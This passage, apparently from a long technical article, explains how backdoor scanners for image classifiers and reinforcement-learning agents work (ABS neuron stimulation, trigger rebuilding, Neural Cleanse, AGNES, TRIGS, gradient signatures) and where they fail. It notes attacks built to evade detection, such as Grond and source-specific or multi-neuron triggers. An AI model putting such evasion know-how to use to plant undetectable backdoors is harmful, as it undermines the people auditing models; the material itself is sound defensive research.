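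ABS estimates each curve from a limited number of points. For each point, it runs only the layers after the chosen neuron, since the outputs of the earlier layers don't change. Sampling is reasonable because the curve is continuous.

ABS first needs a range of activation values to test. ReLU activations can't be negative, so the lowest value is 0, but there is no highest value. ABS starts from the neuron's activation on the clean picture and moves outwards in both directions. Beyond the last turn point, every class's curve is a straight line, so when all the curves have kept a constant slope for several samples in a row, ABS has probably passed that point. To check this on the way up, it makes each step exponentially larger and stops if the slopes stay the same. On the way down, it checks a fixed number of evenly spaced points between its current position and 0.

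This rule can stop too early. In the worked example, suppose ABS starts at 20, takes samples at 24, 28 and 32, and then doubles its steps to reach 40, 56 and 88. The car logit is 0.1 at all of these points, so ABS would miss the whole peak between 60 and 80. In a real network with many more neurons, another class's curve will often change slope in that range and keep the sampling going, but this isn't guaranteed.

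The rule also depends on the network having turn points. *Spiking* networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, don't have ReLU turn points, and *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attributes ABS's many false positives on these networks to that lack.

Within the range, ABS adds samples where a class's curve seems to bend. If three neighbouring samples aren't close to lying on a straight line, it takes more samples between them. This saves time on long straight stretches, but it can miss a narrow peak between two samples on the flat part of the curve.

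To make this less likely, ABS offsets the sample points for different classes by a fixed distance. Suppose it samples the car curve of the worked example at 40, 60 and 80. All three values are 0.1, so they lie on a straight line and ABS misses the peak at 70. Now suppose that whatever raises "car" also lowers "airplane", so that the airplane logit is 0.9 − 0.08 × κ. Sampling this curve at 40, 60 and 80 would give 0.9 each time, and ABS would still miss the peak. With an offset of 5, it samples the airplane curve at 45, 65 and 85 and gets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. These values aren't on a straight line, so ABS takes more samples in between and finds the car peak.

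The offset helps because turn points come from inner neurons, which usually affect several classes at once, so when one class's curve bends, the others may bend nearby. It is a little odd that ABS needs the offset, since one run of the network returns the logits of every class. A scanner could therefore check all the curves at all six points. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this alternative.

Even careful sampling can miss something that an exact method would find. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Along one line of inputs, evenly spaced samples all showed "weak left" in a stretch where the exact calculation also found a region of "strong left". ABS's extra samples reduce this risk but don't remove it.

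### Ranking the neurons

ABS turns the curves into a score for each neuron. For each class, it takes every picture that doesn't belong to that class and calculates

rise = highest sampled logit on the curve − logit on the unaltered picture

It leaves out pictures of the class itself, whose logit is normally high already. For each neuron and class, ABS then keeps only the smallest rise over the remaining pictures. The neuron's score is its largest such rise minus its second largest:

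score = largest class rise − second-largest class rise

Suppose the scanner tests three neurons on pictures of a deer, a frog and a truck. The table gives invented rises for the two classes that the neurons affect most:

| Neuron and class | Deer picture | Frog picture | Truck picture | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, airplane | 9 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| A, bird | 7 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| B, airplane | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
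| B, bird | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C, airplane | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C, bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A, with class rises of 8 and 7, scores 1. Neuron B, with class rises of 6 and 1, scores 5, so it ranks above A even though A raises "airplane" more. Neuron C also scores 1.

Subtracting the second-largest rise filters out neurons that respond to a feature shared by several classes. Neuron A might respond to wings, which are evidence for both an airplane and a bird. A neuron that has learned the yellow square should raise only "airplane", because the square always came with that label in the poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues show two real neurons from a ten-class photo classifier. Both raise class 0, but the normal one also raises class 7 by a similar amount, which suggests that the two classes share a feature.

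A planted trigger is supposed to work on every picture, so a neuron that carries its effect should raise the target class on every picture. Using the smallest rise filters out neurons that raise a class only on some pictures. Neuron C, for example, raises "airplane" by 12 on the deer picture but hardly at all on the other two. If ABS averaged the rises instead, C would score about 4.7 and B about 4.3, so C would rank first.

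Both choices can also lower the score of a neuron that belongs to a backdoor. If the neuron also strongly raises a second class, the subtraction removes most of its score. If its effect is weak on a single unusual picture, the minimum comes from that picture, even if the effect is strong on the others. ABS partly compensates for this by keeping the ten highest-scoring neurons instead of only the top one.

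A curve may also have no highest point. If its last segment slopes upwards, the logit keeps growing with x. The measured rise then depends on where the sampling stopped, and an ordinary neuron can get a high score from activations that no picture would produce.

### Why almost any clean picture will do

A picture with a thousand pixel values is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. In a clean network, each class probably occupies scattered regions of this space, since a slightly altered picture of a deer is still a picture of a deer. If a backdoor makes the network label any picture with the yellow square "airplane", then every picture of a deer, frog or truck is within a few changed pixels of a point labeled "airplane". Liu and colleagues therefore expect the target class's region to cut across the whole input space.

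They expect the same thing inside the network. In the example with neurons α and β, the car output can be drawn as the height of a landscape, with α's activation increasing to the east and β's to the north. Before the attack, the landscape has a hill, because the network classifies an input as a car only for certain combinations of α and β. The attack adds a sharp ridge that runs from south to north at α = 70, whatever β's activation is.

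The clean picture sets the starting point, and stimulating α means walking due east or west from there. The walk crosses the hill only if it starts at the right latitude, so a normal feature may show up on some pictures and not on others. The walk always crosses the ridge, which is why the smallest rise is a useful measure and why ABS can work with only one picture per class. Still, Liu notes in the instructions for the published code that using 50 pictures instead of ten can make the results more stable.

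Later work on UNICORN, the method that searches for a trigger in another representation of the picture, supports a broader version of this idea. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a direction in activation space that may combine many neurons. The trigger moves the activations to a particular value along that direction, and the network then outputs the target class regardless of the activations that describe the rest of the picture. ABS searches for the special case in which this direction lines up closely with a single neuron.

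The difference matters when the direction involves many neurons. Suppose it depends equally on 100 of them, and the trigger raises each one by 2. A scanner that changes only one neuron would have to raise it by 200 to move the same distance along the direction. ABS sets no upper limit in advance, so it might try such a value, but a change that large could have many other effects on the output.

### Whether one neuron is enough

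Like most scanners, ABS assumes that the trigger works on nearly any input. It also assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target's logit. If the trigger works only on some classes, stimulating the neuron no longer raises that logit on nearly every input. If the backdoor needs several neurons at once, stimulating them one at a time may miss it. For example, if the network outputs "car" only when neurons α and β are both above 70, raising α while β stays at 0 has no effect.

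Liu and colleagues base the second assumption on how attackers poison training data. The trigger is the only difference between a poisoned picture and its original, so the network should learn it as a strong feature of the target class. They think one neuron or a small set of neurons most likely represents such a feature. Attacks that hijack a chosen neuron in an already trained network fit the assumption by design.

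This makes the assumption plausible for those attacks, but nothing in gradient descent forces a network to store a feature in one neuron. ABS can still find a backdoor that is spread over several neurons, as long as at least one of them is strong enough by itself. In the backdoored networks that Liu and colleagues scanned, an average of two to eight of the ten suspects led to working triggers, depending on the type of network.

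Other researchers doubt that this is common. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) points to triggers with two parts that must both be present. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the ABS code and concluded that the assumption rarely holds in practice.

ABS could in principle stimulate groups of neurons together. Liu and colleagues write that this would need few changes to the program but would make the search much larger. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and each neuron in a group can take many values. A scanner would need a good way to guess which neurons work together before testing them.

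### What stimulation costs

Liu and colleagues found that stimulation took 35 seconds on the quickest network they timed, a ten-class photo classifier. It took 270 seconds on a 110-layer classifier for the same photos, 4,320 seconds on a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 18,000 seconds (five hours) on a face recognition network with 2,622 classes. On the face network, building triggers for the suspects took only another 300 seconds, so nearly all the scanning time went into finding the suspects.

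Liu and colleagues attribute the long running times to the networks' millions of neurons. Neuron count can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet and face networks share the same basic design, yet the face network took about four times as long. ABS used one picture per class, so for the face network it also had to process 2.6 times as many pictures and compare 2.6 times as many logits for each one.

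In a convolutional layer of an image network, the neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the picture form a feature map. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, found in the source code that ABS sets every neuron in a feature map to the same value at once. A layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 neurons therefore needs 64 stimulations per value instead of 65,536. So "one neuron" in ABS's second assumption often means one feature map.

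Dhonthi and colleagues argue that this stimulus can be too strong, because the neurons in a map would never all be that active on a real picture. Their tool, AGNES, groups neurons that have similar activations on clean pictures and stimulates only the neuron nearest the centre of each group. They expect the neurons that respond to a trigger to fall into the same group, since all of them should be fairly inactive without it. In convolutional networks, AGNES stimulates about 10% of the neurons.

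The savings were smaller than this suggests. The table compares the times, in seconds, on seven traffic sign classifiers. The first three have only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and the other four have convolutional layers:

| Network | AGNES, grouping | AGNES, stimulation | AGNES, total | ABS, stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 27 | 120 | 147 | 301 |
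| FC2 | 42 | 131 | 173 | 175 |
| FC3 | 63 | 121 | 184 | 211 |
| NN1 | 1,684 | 156 | 1,840 | 174 |
| LeNet | 99 | 133 | 232 | 134 |
| AlexNet | 446 | 234 | 680 | 236 |
| VGG | 681 | 330 | 1,011 | 342 |

AGNES roughly halved the time on one of the three networks without convolutional layers and saved little on the other two. It took longer than ABS overall on all four convolutional networks. ABS already treated each feature map as one unit in those networks, so AGNES could save little stimulation time, and the grouping added much more time than it saved. Dhonthi and colleagues used 5,000 pictures for the grouping and suggest that using fewer pictures or a faster grouping method would help.

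### Suspects that no picture can activate

Many of the neurons that stimulation flags have nothing to do with a backdoor, as Dhonthi and colleagues point out. ABS lists ten suspects even for a clean network, so being on the list is weak evidence by itself. A peak in the curve shows what would happen if the neuron reached a certain activation while its neighbours stayed the same, but not that any image can produce that activation pattern.

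In a backdoored network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues show one normal neuron and one backdoor neuron with similar stimulation curves, which made both suspects. They ran the network on all their pictures, with and without the trigger. The normal neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, and its curve shows no unusual rise at that value. The backdoor neuron reached 10.4 on a picture with the trigger. A scanner doesn't have pictures with the trigger, so it has to search for pixels that can drive each suspect neuron to its peak.

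## Rebuilding a trigger from a suspect neuron

Neurons in the same layer respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so pixels that raise one neuron's activation usually affect other neurons too. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. Because of it, there may be no picture that brings a suspect neuron to its peak.

### Confounding

Suppose two neurons respond to the same pixel, whose value p ranges from 0 to 1. The suspect neuron α has an activation of 10p, its neighbour β has an activation of 8p, and the airplane logit is α − β. On a clean picture with p = 0.2, α is 2, β is 1.6 and the logit is 0.4. Stimulation sets α to 10 while β stays at 1.6, which raises the logit to 8.4. To bring α to 10 by changing the picture, the scanner has to set p to 1. That also raises β to 8, so the logit only reaches 2.

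Liu and colleagues expect a backdoor neuron, such as one that has learned the yellow square, to be much less confounded than a normal neuron, because the network must respond to the square whatever else the picture contains. Changing a few pixels should be enough to raise the neuron's activation while its neighbours' activations stay roughly the same.

This fits the two suspects in the handwritten digit network. The normal neuron, which never exceeded 1.8, probably has its peak at activations that never occurred in training, while the backdoor neuron reached 10.4 because the network had learned to use that value from poisoned pictures. Still, a picture outside the dataset might push the normal neuron past 1.8, so ABS has to run a gradient search to look for one.

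Liu and colleagues recorded how much the search could raise the activation of suspect neurons across the networks they scanned, both for neurons that led to working triggers and for those that didn't. The table shows the increase as a multiple of the neuron's original activation, along with the highest logit before and after applying the trigger. NiN, VGG and ResNet are standard designs for image classifiers.

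| Network | Failed suspects: increase | Failed suspects: logit | Successful suspects: increase | Successful suspects: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, photos | 7.6 | 9.2 → 17.8 | 102 | 10.0 → 113.2 |
| VGG, photos | 5.8 | −0.5 → 0.9 | 10.7 | −0.4 → 9.2 |
| ResNet32, photos | 0.8 | 2.0 → 6.5 | 4.9 | 11.1 → 36.2 |
| Age classifier | 8.2 | 0 → 1.9 | 20.3 | 2.1 → 3.8 |

The logits are weak evidence for confounding, since a trigger that changes the network's answer must raise the target's logit. The activations are better evidence, because the same search raised the failed suspects' activations much less, as expected if neighbouring neurons interfered. The evidence from the age classifier is less clear, because its logit rose by about the same amount for both kinds of suspect.

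### The reconstruction loss

For each suspect, ABS starts with a trigger array that copies the clean picture and a mask of random numbers. It stamps the trigger on the picture with the same blending rule as Neural Cleanse, then changes both arrays by gradient descent to lower

loss = w₁ × change in the other neurons − w₂ × activation of the suspect + w₃ × mask size − w₄ × similarity to the original picture

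The suspect neuron's activation enters the loss with a minus sign, so raising it lowers the loss. The first term penalises changes to the rest of the layer, which is meant to recreate the conditions of the stimulation. The mask term keeps the patch small, and a further large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a fixed budget, which is 6% of the picture in most of the experiments. The similarity term matters only for image filters.

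Suppose the weights for a patch are 1, 1 and 0.1. One candidate raises the suspect neuron to 70, changes the other neurons by 5 in total and covers 60 pixels, so its loss is 5 − 70 + 6 = −59. Another candidate of the same size raises the suspect to 75 but changes the other neurons by 40, so its loss is 40 − 75 + 6 = −29. The first patch has the lower loss, so it is the better result for gradient descent, even though it stimulates the suspect less.

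The loss doesn't include the target class, so the search doesn't optimize the patch to produce "airplane". Checking whether the finished patch makes the model classify deer and trucks as airplanes is therefore a real test of the suspect neuron.

The formula as printed has two weaknesses. It subtracts the other neurons' original activations from their new ones without taking absolute values, so the search could lower the loss by pushing those neurons below their original levels, although the surrounding text makes clear that they should not change. The formula also rewards raising the suspect neuron's activation past the peak that stimulation found. In the earlier car logit example, the peak was at 70 and the effect had vanished by 80, so a search that reached 90 would have overshot the useful range.

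In the version for the TrojAI competition, Liu added a term that raises the target's logit. This should discourage the search from overshooting, since the logit falls again beyond the peak. But it also makes the method more like Neural Cleanse. A search that tries to raise the "airplane" logit can succeed by producing a wing, in which case its success reveals less about the neuron.

The weights seem to matter little for patches. Liu and colleagues varied w₂ from 0.000001 to 0.01 and w₃ from 0.5 to 5,000, and the average success rate of the rebuilt triggers (REASR) stayed at 98%. They tested only backdoored networks of one design, so we can't tell from this test whether some of these settings would also produce more working "triggers" in clean networks.

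### Rebuilding an image filter

Liu and colleagues also used two Instagram filters as triggers: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it black and white with a bluish tint. To rebuild them, ABS replaces the patch with a formula that computes each new pixel as a weighted combination of the original pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. Gradient descent adjusts these weights instead of a mask and a pattern.

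A formula that can alter the whole picture could easily destroy it. The similarity term prevents this with SSIM, a standard measure that ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for pictures that look more alike. REASR was 98% for values of the term's weight, w₄, from 0.1 to 10, but fell to 25% at 100 and 10% at 1,000, presumably because the search could then hardly alter the picture. The method cannot handle filters that need more than one such step.

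### From ten triggers to a verdict

Building triggers for only the ten top-ranked suspects saves time, but it can miss the neuron that carries the backdoor. Shen and colleagues found a backdoored TrojAI network in which that neuron ranked 134th, and none of the ten triggers worked.

When several suspect neurons led to working triggers, Liu and colleagues also tried raising the activations of all those neurons together. In the 15 networks they tested, the resulting triggers looked no better than those built from a single neuron.

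For a ten-class photo classifier with one picture per class, ABS builds each trigger from three pictures and measures its REASR on the other seven. Some of the published scores don't fit this split. Two individual photo classifiers scored 90%, which is impossible with seven pictures but matches nine out of ten. Two traffic sign classifiers with 43 classes scored 95% and 98%, which match 41 and 42 out of 43. The scores may therefore include the pictures used to build the triggers, which would make them slightly too high.

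ABS then compares the suspect neuron's score with the scores of 100 random neurons. If the random neurons mostly score below 30% and the suspect scores 95%, ABS flags the network. If many random neurons also score around 90%, the network's classes are easy to reach from almost any neuron, so a score of 95% is weak evidence of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues don't give a formula for how far outside the random neurons' range a score must be. The released code instead uses a fixed limit, which Qiu and colleagues report as 88%.

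Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Half estimated a person's age group and half predicted gender. One age network had a REASR of 88%, and its rebuilt trigger made it assign most faces to the group aged 25 to 32. The other 14 age networks scored between 11% and 57%. Liu and colleagues called the high-scoring network fairly suspicious, or at least faulty. One gender network scored 86%, but it hardly stood out because others scored 83% and 80%. A fixed limit of 85% would have flagged both networks, although the evidence against the age network was much stronger.

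### The 2019 evaluation

The main test covered 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones, across seven network designs and six datasets. Liu and colleagues trained 170 of the backdoored networks themselves, using five patches, two faint patterns spread over the picture, and the two filters as triggers. For most triggers, they trained separate networks with 1%, 9% and 50% of the training data poisoned. The other seven backdoored networks came from earlier backdoor research. ABS received one clean picture per class.

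Almost every reported REASR for the backdoored networks was between 90% and 100%. The lowest was 77%, for a network that finds road signs in street photos and had a picture of a bomb as its trigger. The clean version of that network scored 5%, so the two were easy to tell apart. The gap was smallest for two photo classifier designs, where the highest clean score was 80% and the lowest backdoored score was 90%.

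ABS worked fairly well even without real pictures. Liu and colleagues generated an artificial picture for each class by adjusting pixels until the network strongly recognised that class. With these pictures, 20 of 23 backdoored photo classifiers still had a REASR of at least 80%.

The original ABS paper gives a single score for each combination of network design and trigger, so its results don't show how well ABS works at each poisoning rate. Qiu and colleagues reran the released code on networks with a small white patch as the trigger. When they had poisoned 11% or less of the training data, the REASR fell below the code's limit, although the planted triggers still worked on more than 99% of pictures. Their results match the original scores only at the highest poisoning rate. A published score of 100% is hard to reconcile with the rerun if it is an average over all three rates, because ABS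 must then have scored 100% at 1% poisoning too. There is no conflict if the score is the best of the three, but the original paper doesn't specify which it is.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks and reported a "detection accuracy" for both scanners. These are the results for patches and faint patterns:

| Network | ABS | Neural Cleanse, one picture per class | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
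|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, photos | 98% | 22% | 67% |
| VGG, photos | 98% | 27% | 60% |
| ResNet32, photos | 100% | 7% | 73% |
| ResNet110, photos | 100% | 7% | 73% |
| NiN, traffic signs | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| ResNet110, traffic signs | 98% | 33% | 67% |
| LeNet, traffic signs | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The columns measure different things. The Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored networks for which the scanner flagged the true target class, averaged over five runs. The ABS column gives the average REASR, which measures how often the rebuilt triggers caused the networks to misclassify inputs.

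A scanner's average REASR can differ from its detection rate, which depends on the threshold for flagging a network. Suppose a scanner rebuilds triggers for two backdoored networks, and the triggers work on 100% and 70% of pictures, for an average REASR of 85%. If the scanner flags networks with a REASR above 88%, it detects one of the two, so its detection rate is 50%. With a threshold of 60%, it detects both, and the rate is 100%.

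The ABS figures in the comparison don't always match the paper's own scores either. The three road sign detectors had REASRs of 97%, 77% and 98%, which average about 91%, but the comparison gives 100%. For ImageNet, it gives 95%, although seven scores were 100%.

ABS might well have looked better with a true detection rate. Every reported score for a backdoored network was higher than the highest score for a clean network of the same design, so setting a threshold for each design could have separated them perfectly. But choosing those thresholds requires knowing the scores first, which a user scanning one unfamiliar network can't do. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, had to use its standard threshold.

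The conditions also favoured ABS. The triggers covered about 6% of the picture, close to the largest size Neural Cleanse could handle in these tests, and one picture per class is far less data than it normally uses. But even with the full training set, Neural Cleanse missed more than a fifth of the backdoored networks of every design except LeNet, of which there was only one.

The comparison also lacks a false positive rate for ABS. Liu and colleagues preferred to report raw REASRs because the verdicts depend on the scanner's settings, but a user has to choose those settings and act on the verdict. The paper does give false positive rates for Neural Cleanse. With its default settings and one picture per class, it wrongly flagged 15% of clean NiN networks, 15% of clean ResNets and no clean VGG networks.

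### Verdicts in later tests

Later studies counted ABS's verdicts. Wang and colleagues did so while testing FeatureRE, their scanner for triggers that aren't patches, and gave ABS ten clean pictures per class:

| Networks and trigger | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, patch | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Photos, filter | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Photos, WaNet warp | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
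| Photos, new pattern per picture | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic signs, WaNet warp | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Digits, WaNet warp | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

ABS was still good at finding patches and raised few false alarms. It missed seven of the 20 filter backdoors, though its designers had reported REASRs of at least 90% for filters. It wasn't built for warps or patterns that change with every picture.

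The TrojAI networks were harder for ABS. Shen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for ABS in round 1 and 72% for Neural Cleanse. In rounds 2 to 4, ABS's accuracy rose from 62% to 79%, but its AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than chance. An accuracy of 79% with an AUC of 0.55 probably means most of the networks were clean, so a scanner could be right most of the time by flagging very few. Many of these networks had triggers that worked on only one source class, which violates one of ABS's assumptions. Results on TrojAI networks varied with the test, though. In *EX-RAY* (2021), ABS caught 254 of 276 backdoored networks.

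*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared scanners on ten backdoored networks for each of eight attacks. ABS couldn't run on one attack, which adds a module to the network. On each of the other seven, its average anomaly index was above the usual threshold of 2, and the highest average was 15.6. Neural Cleanse's average index was above 2 on six attacks. The comparison doesn't include scores for clean networks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this threshold would cause.

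ABS was less good at rebuilding the trigger's exact shape. The planted triggers covered nine pixels, while ABS's masks had sizes of 16 to 18 and Neural Cleanse's were mostly between 2.6 and 8.6. For the six attacks where Pang and colleagues could measure overlap with the planted trigger, Neural Cleanse's masks overlapped more in four and ABS's in two. Pang and colleagues suggest that ABS loses precision because it works from one neuron, while the network may have stored the trigger in several.

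### Running times

Liu and colleagues timed both scanners with one picture per class. The times for ABS include stimulation and building triggers:

| Network | Classes | ABS, seconds | Neural Cleanse, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, photos | 10 | 115 | 330 |
| ResNet110, photos | 10 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| LeNet, traffic signs | 43 | 220 | 1,256 |
| NiN, traffic signs | 43 | 234 | 15,800 |
| ResNet110, traffic signs | 43 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
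| VGG, ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,920 | did not finish |
| VGG, faces | 2,622 | 18,300 | did not finish in 96 hours |

Unlike ABS, Neural Cleanse needs more trigger searches when there are more classes, but this can't explain the whole difference. The NiN traffic sign network has 4.3 times as many classes as the photo network, and each search also uses 4.3 times as many pictures. Together these should make Neural Cleanse take about 18 times as long, but it took 48 times as long.

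The paper also doesn't specify whether the times for ABS include building triggers for the 100 random neurons used in the verdict. On the NiN photo network, building triggers took 80 of the 115 seconds. If those 80 seconds cover only the ten suspect neurons, another 100 triggers at the same speed would add about 800 seconds, making ABS slower than Neural Cleanse on this network.

In other tests, ABS was about as fast as Neural Cleanse on networks with few classes. Pang and colleagues measured about 1,900 seconds for ABS and 1,800 for Neural Cleanse. On TrojAI's round 1 networks, Shen and colleagues measured 543 seconds for ABS and 624 for Neural Cleanse. ABS was much faster on ImageNet, where scanning for backdoors that work on every class took it about 1.4 hours per network, compared with about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse. ABS correctly classified all 14 of those networks, half of which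 were backdoored. It also correctly classified all 13 networks in a set that included backdoors for a single source class, but those scans took four and a half days each.

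## Using gradient sizes and neuron noise as warning signs

ABS flags a network only after building a trigger that works. Other scanners classify the whole network without building one, using the size and pattern of its gradients or the mistakes it makes when the scanner disturbs many neurons at once.

### What the size of a gradient shows

A large gradient means a logit or the loss is sensitive to small changes in the pixels or weights. A few yellow pixels can change a backdoored network's answer, so a large gradient looks like a good warning sign.

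But clean networks are sensitive too, since a good classifier should respond strongly to the outline of a wing. The gradient can also give no sign of a backdoor. In the earlier example, the car logit peaks when neuron α reaches 70 but stays at 0.1 for every activation below 60, so its gradient with respect to α is 0 on a clean picture, where α is 20.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured sensitivity in photo classifiers with ten kinds of backdoor. One of their measures is an upper limit on how much a channel, or feature map, can amplify a change in its input. The table shows the highest limit in each network for four of the attacks:

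| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| Patch | 6.59 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 6.22 |
| Faint overlay | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 3.78 | 4.33 | 3.14 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 18.7 |

The patch and the overlay worked on at least 98.9% of pictures, but the networks with these backdoors sometimes scored lower than the clean one. Grond, an attack designed to leave few traces in the weights, scored lowest on three of the four datasets. Only DFBA, which runs the backdoor through a single channel in each layer, stands out. A threshold of 10 would detect it and miss the other three attacks. The table includes only one clean network per dataset, so it doesn't show how much clean networks vary.

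Tajalli and colleagues also propose a measure more specific to backdoors. They take how much the trigger changes a channel's activation in the suspect network, divide it by how much the trigger changes it in a clean network trained on the same data, and multiply the result by the channel's limit. This separates sensitivity to the trigger from general sensitivity, but a scanner has neither the trigger nor the clean network.

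Xu and colleagues also note that a steep response around the trigger can help hide a backdoor from trigger inversion. A sensitivity test might do better on such a network, but only if it measured the gradient in the right place.

### An image for every class

TRIGS, the method that Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) describe in *TRIGS*, avoids relying on the gradient at a clean picture. It starts from a random image and takes 200 gradient steps, changing the pixels each time to lower one class's logit. It does this for every class, then makes a second set of images that raise the logits instead. For each image it minimises

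loss = ± logit + a × brightness penalty + b × roughness penalty

where the plus sign lowers the logit and the minus sign raises it. The first penalty discourages large pixel values and the second discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Without them, the images might contain no useful pattern. A ten-class network gives 20 images, which together form its signature.

If the network has learned the yellow square, adding the square may be the easiest way to lower the logit for deer, frog, truck or any other class except airplane, so traces of the square can turn up in many images. When TRIGS raises the logits, there is a strong reason to expect the square only in the airplane image. This may explain why, on CIFAR-10 networks, the images that lower logits gave an AUC of 0.96 and those that raise them gave 0.60, which surprised Hussein and colleagues.

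The signature of a network with 1,000 classes contains 2,000 images, which is a lot to feed to a classifier. TRIGS can shrink the signature by computing 11 statistics at each pixel position, including the minimum, the mean, the median and the spread. It computes them for the lowering images, for the raising images and for both sets together, which gives 33 numbers per position regardless of the number of classes.

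Nothing in this procedure defines how a backdoored signature should look. TRIGS trains a second network to tell the two kinds apart, using signatures from networks already labelled clean or backdoored. Hussein and colleagues used between 1,000 and 2,000 labelled networks for each dataset and tested on 200 others. These are the AUCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
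|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| TRIGS, all images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

MM-BD searches for a class whose logit can exceed all the others by an unusually wide margin. Unlike TRIGS, neither MM-BD nor K-Arm learns from labelled networks, so TRIGS used much more information. The ImageNet networks were vision transformers, whereas those in the other two columns were convolutional. The better version of TRIGS classified 87% of the ImageNet networks correctly, or about 26 errors in 200.

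Someone scanning an unfamiliar network may also have to train the labelled example networks. Hussein and colleagues tried this with 1,000 small networks, training the scanner's examples on 4–10% of Tiny ImageNet and the networks under test on a separate half. With 6% of the data, TRIGS worked very well when both groups had the same design. When the test networks had a different design, the AUC fell to about 0.8–0.9. Cutting the number of example networks to 250 did little harm, but cutting it to 100 made the results worse.

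### Gradients of a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions in an environment to collect rewards. In LavaWorld, one of the environments in the TrojAI competition, a clean agent learns to avoid lava. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacobians to look for backdoored agents. A Jacobian is a table of gradients with one row for each output and one column for each input number. Here the outputs are the agent's scores for the possible actions and its estimate of future reward, and the inputs are the numbers that describe its observation. With three actions, one reward estimate and 100 input numbers, each observation would give 400 gradients.

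The team at the research institute SRI computed these tables for many observations that contained no trigger. They added a measure of how undecided the agent was between actions, then trained a classifier on agents already labelled clean or backdoored. The classifier ignores the order of the observations, since it carries no information about a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 99% on the LavaWorld agents and 98% on a second set, Randomized LavaWorld, without tuning the method for the new environment. The second result is stronger evidence because the agents in the first set were easy to tell apart. Classifiers that used only weight statistics, without gradients, also reached 99% on the first set, but 95% on the second.

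In an example that Reese and colleagues show, the clean agent has negative gradients that count against moving into the lava, and the backdoored agent has no such negative values. The warning sign is this missing sensitivity, so a scanner that looked only for large gradients could easily pass the backdoored agent. The size of the gradients may not be what distinguishes these agents from clean ones.

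Observations without a trigger may also be unusually informative in these environments. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) describes attacks in both that use triggers from the agent's normal range of observations. Such triggers probably resemble ordinary observations more than a yellow square resembles an ordinary photograph. Even so, the 99% result required enough clean observations from long runs of the agent.

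TRIGS and the Jacobian method both produce a score but no trigger that a person could test. Reese and colleagues raise the same objection to classifiers trained on weights, which can also overfit to their training examples. They suggest screening networks with a fast classifier, then using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

### Gradients of the weights

The SRI team also tried using weight gradients. They built candidate triggers, stamped them on inputs and computed the gradients with respect to the weights on those inputs. They then trained a classifier on histograms of these gradients from labelled networks. In one TrojAI round of image classifiers, using the gradients instead of the plain weights raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90. In a round of networks that detect malicious PDF files, it rose from 0.67 to 0.91.

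On a harder set of object detectors, the AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the candidate triggers may not have activated the backdoors, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent pattern. If the first explanation is right, the gradients were measured with the backdoors switched off, as in the example with neuron α.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, found a difference without using any trigger. They changed the weights to raise the loss on clean pictures, which they call clean unlearning. During one pass through the pictures, they recorded the norm of the loss gradient with respect to each neuron's weights. The norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared values, so a neuron with two weights and gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm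 of 0.5.

The average norms were larger in backdoored networks than in a clean one. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 10% of the training data poisoned for the backdoored networks. They link the difference to stronger activations. In that layer, the highest average activation of any neuron was 1.71 in a backdoored network and 0.57 in the clean one.

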